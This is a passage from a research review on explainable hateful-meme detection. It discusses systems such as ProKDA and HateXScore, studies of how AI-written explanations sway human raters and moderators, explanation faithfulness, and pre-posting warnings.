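Xu and colleagues think that explaining lowers accuracy because the model has to learn two tasks at once. Their system, ProKDA, separates the tasks into stages.

GPT-4o prepares the background knowledge in a way that resembles the work of HatReD's annotators. It receives a training meme with its label and target, and writes one or two search queries for Wikipedia. It then uses the results to describe what the text and image each convey and how they work together. Qwen2.5-VL is trained in three stages. In the first, it learns to write this background knowledge. In the second, it learns to answer only yes or no. In the third, it is trained again on the training memes on which it was less than 60% certain, this time to prefer the correct answer over the opposite one.

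The second stage alone gives an F1 of 75.2 on Hateful Memes. Adding the background stage before it raises the F1 to 81.8, and adding the third stage raises it to 83.4, which is 2.3 points above ExPO-HM.

However, ProKDA no longer explains first. Its final detector answers only yes or no, and a moderator who wants an explanation has to request it separately. The background knowledge affects the verdict through training, but the explanation the moderator reads does not affect it. This is close to post-hoc explanation again, except that the same model both judges and explains.

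The explanations did get much better. Three master's students with experience of annotating hateful memes rated them from 1 to 5, as did two LLM judges. These are the ratings for soundness, which covers whether an explanation is logical and consistent with the meme and the HatReD reason:

| Rater | Untuned model | After the background stage | ProKDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.83 | 4.05 | 4.23 |
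| GPT-5 | 1.98 | 3.33 | 3.56 |
| Humans | 2.14 | 3.51 | 3.67 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the background stage. GPT-4o mini scores every version more than half a point higher than the humans do, while GPT-5 scores slightly lower than they do. All three rank the versions in the same order, and their scores show roughly the same gain.

The judges in *ExPO-HM* differ even more. Five of them rated the same ExPO-HM explanations, and their averages ranged from 5.0 (GPT-5) to 7.0 (Google's Gemma 3), but all five rated ExPO-HM above the other training methods. The ratings are therefore useful for comparing systems rated by the same judge, but not for comparing scores from different judges.

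### Testing whether the quoted words matter

An LLM judge can say whether an explanation resembles a human one, but not whether the verdict depended on what the explanation mentions. Lee's later work with Yujia Hu looks at this question for hateful text. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, average four components, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Conclusion:** the explanation states whether the text is hateful.
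- **Quotation:** the explanation quotes part of the text, and those words influence the verdict. To test this, the software masks the quoted words and measures how far the model's probability of "hateful" moves. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the component is 0.6. For a "not hateful" verdict, the component is 1 minus the change.
- **Target group:** the explanation names a protected group from a chosen list, by default one from the United Nations, and connects it with the hateful content.
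- **Consistency:** a "hateful" verdict has both a quotation score of at least 0.3 and a named group.

Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the models' explanations. On the HateCheck dataset, for example, Mistral-7B often reached the correct verdict while quoting words that had little to do with it. It was right 85.3% of the time but averaged only 0.16 for quotation, while GPT-4o was right 92.2% of the time and averaged 0.81.

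Three experts then judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations for quotation and target group. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.758 for quotation and 0.731 for target group. Adding the automatic scores as a fourth rater raised it slightly, to 0.783 and 0.746. When a model disagreed with the dataset's label, the experts sided with the model 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and with the label 77.3% of the time if it didn't. HateXScore can therefore help find doubtful labels. A comparison with HatReD's reasons can't, because those reasons were written on the assumption that the labels were correct.

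Under HateXScore's published formulas, an explanation of why a text is harmless passes the consistency check only if its quotation score is low, which makes little sense. Some of the reported averages look too high for that rule, so the software may work differently. The target check accepts any group on the list, even the wrong one, so T5's claim that the "face of terrorism" meme vilifies Muslims would pass. HateXScore covers only text, so it cannot yet test whether part of an image influenced a verdict.

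### Larger models and other reference explanations

*ExPO-HM* and Xu and colleagues use small open models in their main comparisons. Mei and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company's safety filters blocked more than 30% of their requests. Xu and colleagues excluded closed models for a similar reason, although they used GPT-4o to write ProKDA's background knowledge. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much of this training a stronger model would need.

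Xing and colleagues tested two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3, on their own dataset, M3. Without any fine-tuning, the models had to explain each hateful meme in a short phrase. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, had the highest ROUGE score when it was given only the meme, at 11.6 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 8.0. On BERTScore, both were nearly level with LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a much weaker open model from early 2024, and all three scored between 97.3 and 97.5. BERTScore is not much use here if it can't separate these models, and ROUGE measures word overlap, which is a crude test for phrases of a few words. These scores therefore don't show that the closed models explain memes badly.

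A fairer test would need good reference explanations, and few exist. *ExPO-HM* describes HatReD as the only open dataset with human-written ones. The human-written explanations from Rizwan and colleagues came later. The other recent sets depend more on AI. Models wrote the M3 phrases, and people voted on whether to keep them. Kmainasi and colleagues use explanations from an earlier project, MemeIntel, and describe them as "human-verified".

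## Whether explanations help moderators and users

In *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, Hee, Chong and Lee make four claims about why explanations matter:

- Moderators need to understand the nature and severity of a flagged meme, and a written reason helps them do so.
- Category labels such as "religion" are too coarse for this, and a full sentence is easier to understand.
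- People who are about to share a hateful meme might reconsider if a warning gave them the reason.
- Researchers need human-written explanations to train models on and to compare their output with.

Lee and colleagues did not test whether explanations help moderators or users. Their evaluators rated explanations for fluency and relevance, but nobody moderated memes with and without explanations, or saw a warning before posting. They introduce the benefit to moderators with the word "intuitively", which is fair because they had no data on it.

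Later researchers have used HatReD's human-written reasons to score explanations, but in *ExPO-HM* a short policy manual worked better for training.

### One-sided explanations

At the same conference, Lee's group presented a test of how explanations affect people. For *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,400 people in the United States how hateful they found 100 tweets. Most of them first read an explanation by GPT-3, an early large language model that newer ones have surpassed.

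The tweets came from HateXplain, a collection in which three annotators had labelled each tweet. The researchers picked 100 tweets, 25 each that zero, one, two and three annotators had called hateful. They asked GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, whatever its label. They did this both with a plain question and with an instruction to think step by step. They also asked for the context of each tweet without mentioning hate.

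The survey had three rounds, each with different people. Respondents in the first round saw only a tweet. Those in the second also saw an explanation for one side. Those in the third saw either both explanations next to each other or the context. Three people rated each combination from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), so each average in the table covers about 150 ratings.

| What respondents saw with the tweet | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
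|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Why it is hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Why it is not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

Plain explanations that wrongly called a tweet hateful raised the average rating for non-hateful tweets by 0.48, and those that wrongly called a tweet not hateful lowered the average for hateful tweets by 0.39. Together, these shifts eliminated the 0.80 difference between the two kinds of tweet that existed without explanations. Explanations that agreed with the label increased the difference to 1.21, or 1.70 for the step-by-step version. People seem to shift their ratings toward whatever the explanation says, which is useful if the explanation is right.

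Respondents could barely tell when GPT-3 was wrong. They rated the plain "hateful" explanations an average of 3.70 out of 5 for soundness when the tweet was hateful and 3.49 when it was not. One harmless tweet suggested that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3 generated an explanation that the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology. Three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three others who read GPT-3's explanation rated it 4, 1 and 4, which changed the majority verdict.

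Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misjudged if the majority verdict of three people differed from that of three other people in the first round. Some verdicts would have changed without any explanation, especially as HateXplain's annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets. If 70% of people consider a tweet hateful, two panels of three will reach different majorities about a third of the time. Chance can't explain all the changes, since some types of explanation changed far fewer verdicts than others. Still, the average ratings are better evidence than the 20% figure.

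The one-sided explanations were also wrong half the time by design, and a working system would hopefully be wrong less often. But the "hateful" condition is quite realistic for a model trained on HatReD, because such a model always explains why a meme is hateful, even when the flag is a mistake.

### Showing both sides

Wang and colleagues recommend showing the arguments for and against side by side. This left the average ratings almost unchanged, so it prevented the harm but, in the plain version, also lost the benefit. Many verdicts still changed with the plain pairs, and fewer changed with the step-by-step pairs. However, the step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, versus 75 for the plain ones, and 69 of the 300 people who received the longer pairs did not scroll down to read everything. A moderator with hundreds of posts to review would presumably read even less.

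*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea more support. In this newer experiment, 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and chose which provision of German criminal law each post violated. An AI assistant gave one group a single suggestion with a short rationale and gave another group arguments for and against several provisions. A third group had no help. Each person with an assistant received correct advice on one illegal post and incorrect advice on another.

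When the advice was wrong, 74% of the people who saw both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46% of those who saw one suggestion. The advantage was largest when the wrong provision was closely related to the right one. When the advice was right, 82.0% of those who saw both sides chose correctly, compared with 86.7% of those who saw one suggestion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw both sides took longer, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

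At face value, the 4.7-point difference means that a single suggestion leads to more correct decisions overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. ProKDA, the strongest of the recent meme detectors, had an F1 of 83.4 on Facebook's memes. F1 isn't quite the same as accuracy, and choosing a provision is a different task from judging a meme, so this is at most a hint that today's detectors are not good enough for one-sided explanations.

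Despite this benefit, neither kind of assistance improved the reasons participants wrote for their own reports. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw one suggestion. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that seeing both sides made people more restrained.

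### Experienced moderators

People recruited online may be easier to sway than those who moderate for a living. For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English text posts, in three blocks of 800:

- the post alone
- the post with the policy rule that it supposedly broke (a generic explanation)
- the post with tags on the relevant words, for example marking one phrase as the target and another as a dehumanising comparison (a structured explanation)

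The researchers used tags from human annotators because the best available model was too unreliable, but they simulated some errors. In each block, a tenth of the posts were harmless but had a false explanation where one was shown, and another tenth were hateful but had the wrong explanation.

Generic explanations made no difference to moderators' speed. Structured ones saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. Nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. Those three had all started with the tagged posts, when they were probably still getting used to the material.

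This supports the complaint about coarse labels. A policy rule is about as informative as a category label, and 20 of the 25 moderators consulted the rule only when in doubt, while three ignored it. But this doesn't show that a HatReD reason would save time. Like the tags, the reason is specific to the meme, but it adds a sentence of about 14 words, while the tags mark something the moderator has to read anyway.

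Neither kind of explanation significantly changed moderators' accuracy, even on posts where the explanation was wrong. This is more reassuring than the GPT-3 results. Professionals who know the policy may be harder to mislead, or tags may be less persuasive than an argument in prose. Calabrese and colleagues changed both factors from the earlier study, so it is unclear which matters more.

Less experienced people can gain accuracy instead of speed. For *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people through a crowdwork site to judge text posts. Without highlights, they were right 67% of the time and took 27 seconds per post. When software highlighted the words that expressed the attack, they were right 79% of the time but took 33 seconds. Highlighting random words left accuracy at 66%, so the gain came from marking the right words, not merely from slowing people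 down.

Highlighting the group mentioned raised accuracy only to 68%, but that was for text posts, which usually name their target. HatReD's emphasis on the specific social target may be more useful for memes, where the target can appear only as a face that the moderator doesn't recognise.

*BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested the text explanations most like HatReD's, which state the prejudice implied by a post in free-form sentences. In a large study with crowdworkers, expert-written explanations improved results on hard toxic examples by 7.2%, while machine-written ones improved them by only 2.4%. The best model in the HatReD paper also fell well short of human writers on relevance.

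### Evidence from memes

Unlike these experiments, *You Know What I Meme* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used memes. Crowdworkers produced the explanations through several stages of writing, annotating and revising. In an online experiment with 127 participants, people who lacked the cultural knowledge behind a meme felt they understood it significantly better after reading these explanations. Machine-written explanations and those crowdworkers wrote in a single stage helped them less.

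This is the closest thing to a direct test of HatReD's main idea, and the result is encouraging. But the participants reported how well they felt they understood the memes, and a fluent but wrong explanation can leave people feeling that they understand a meme. The explanations also came from people, so the result is stronger evidence for the usefulness of reasons like those in HatReD than for the usefulness of the sentences that models learned to write from them.

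Researchers have mostly just rated the explanations that newer meme systems produce. Neither *ExPO-HM* nor the study by Hee and Lee compared moderation decisions made with and without explanations.

In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains its verdicts on abusive language. The participants then spent up to an hour assessing explanations from four open models and answered again. Their average ratings fell by 48% for usefulness and 64% for trustworthiness.

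The largest model was the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was small even for 2024, so the drop is weak evidence about current systems. The participants also rated their own expertise in abusive language at only 2.47 out of 5 on average. They rejected 39% of the reference explanations, which the researchers had built from human annotations in existing datasets, and this result may be more lasting.

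### Why the detector flagged the meme

Hee, Chong and Lee write that moderators and users may want to know why a particular meme was flagged. A model trained on HatReD can't provide that reason, because it receives no information about how the detector classified the meme. Its explanation may be correct about the meme but unrelated to why the detector flagged it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led a model to its output, and these explanations aren't faithful.

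The same three researchers had earlier tried to examine detectors directly in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022). They trained four versions of the vision-language models VilBERT and VisualBERT on Facebook's memes. They then compared the influence of text and image using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each input would affect the output. The image had more influence in all four. One reason they suggest is that the models received 100 regions of each image but only about 14 words of text.

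They also looked at which words the models connected with which parts of the image. In a sexist meme, VisualBERT linked "dishwasher", used as an insult, with the regions showing a woman. This suggests it had learned something about how the insult works, though the evidence is a few selected examples.

VisualBERT wrongly flagged a meme whose text says that goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries. The researchers concluded that the model was biased against the word "Islamic", and they suspected that the bias came from the text alone because the model barely connected the word with any part of the image. If a moderator had used a HatReD-trained model to explain the flag, it would probably have generated an explanation that the meme mocks Muslims, perhaps with reference to an existing insult about goats. This would have given the moderator a plausible reason to remove a remark about food,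 without revealing that the detector had reacted to the word "Islamic".

Their other false alarm is less clear-cut. The meme's text is about ordering a dishwasher and receiving a sandwich maker, and the image includes a woman. The dataset labels it non-hateful, but many people would call it sexist.

Faithfulness may matter less to moderators than this suggests, because they judge the meme, not the detector. If they don't recognise Anne Frank in a meme, they need to know who she is, and a list of influential words and image regions won't tell them. When Calabrese and colleagues asked the Snapchat moderators what usually makes them unsure, they mentioned slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context. In the survey by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, 11 of the 15 researchers wanted explanations that fit human reasoning, and three wanted them to reflect the model's reasoning.

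This is a good defence of explanations as background information, but not of treating them as evidence that the flag was right, since the model would have produced a reason either way. The GPT-3 study suggests that people don't make this distinction reliably. Giving moderators the cultural background without a verdict would probably be safer. In that study, context alone moved the average ratings of both kinds of tweet towards their labels, although Wang and colleagues found that it also changed a fair number of individual verdicts for the worse.

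Anyone repairing a detector, or deciding whether a platform can trust it, needs to know how it works. Systems that generate an explanation before a verdict partly meet this need, because the explanation can affect the verdict. Raters found that the verdict followed logically from the explanation in all of the ExPO-HM outputs they checked, compared with 96% after standard reinforcement learning. But a verdict can follow logically from a mistaken explanation, and agreement between the two doesn't prove that one caused the other.

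### Warning people before they post

Hee, Chong and Lee also want models trained on HatReD to warn people who are about to share a hateful meme. The best evidence for warnings comes from a randomised experiment on Twitter, which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico describe in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021). When Twitter prompted people to reconsider an offensive tweet, they cancelled it 9% of the time and revised it 22%. Only 37% of the revisions were less offensive, so the prompt led to a cancelled or milder tweet in about 17% of cases. Overall, the prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets.

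A modest effect like this is useful on a large platform, since a prompt is easy to show and removes nothing. But Katsaros and colleagues compared prompting people with not prompting them, so the result doesn't show whether giving a specific reason would work better than just asking people to think again. The effect might also be smaller for memes. People can soften their own tweets, but a meme they found elsewhere is harder to edit, so they mostly just choose whether to post it. A reason could help people who hadn't understood the meme, but those who shared it because it was hateful would learn nothing new. Hee, Chong and Lee acknowledge that malicious users could also study systems trained on HatReD to create memes that escape detection, and they strongly discourage this.
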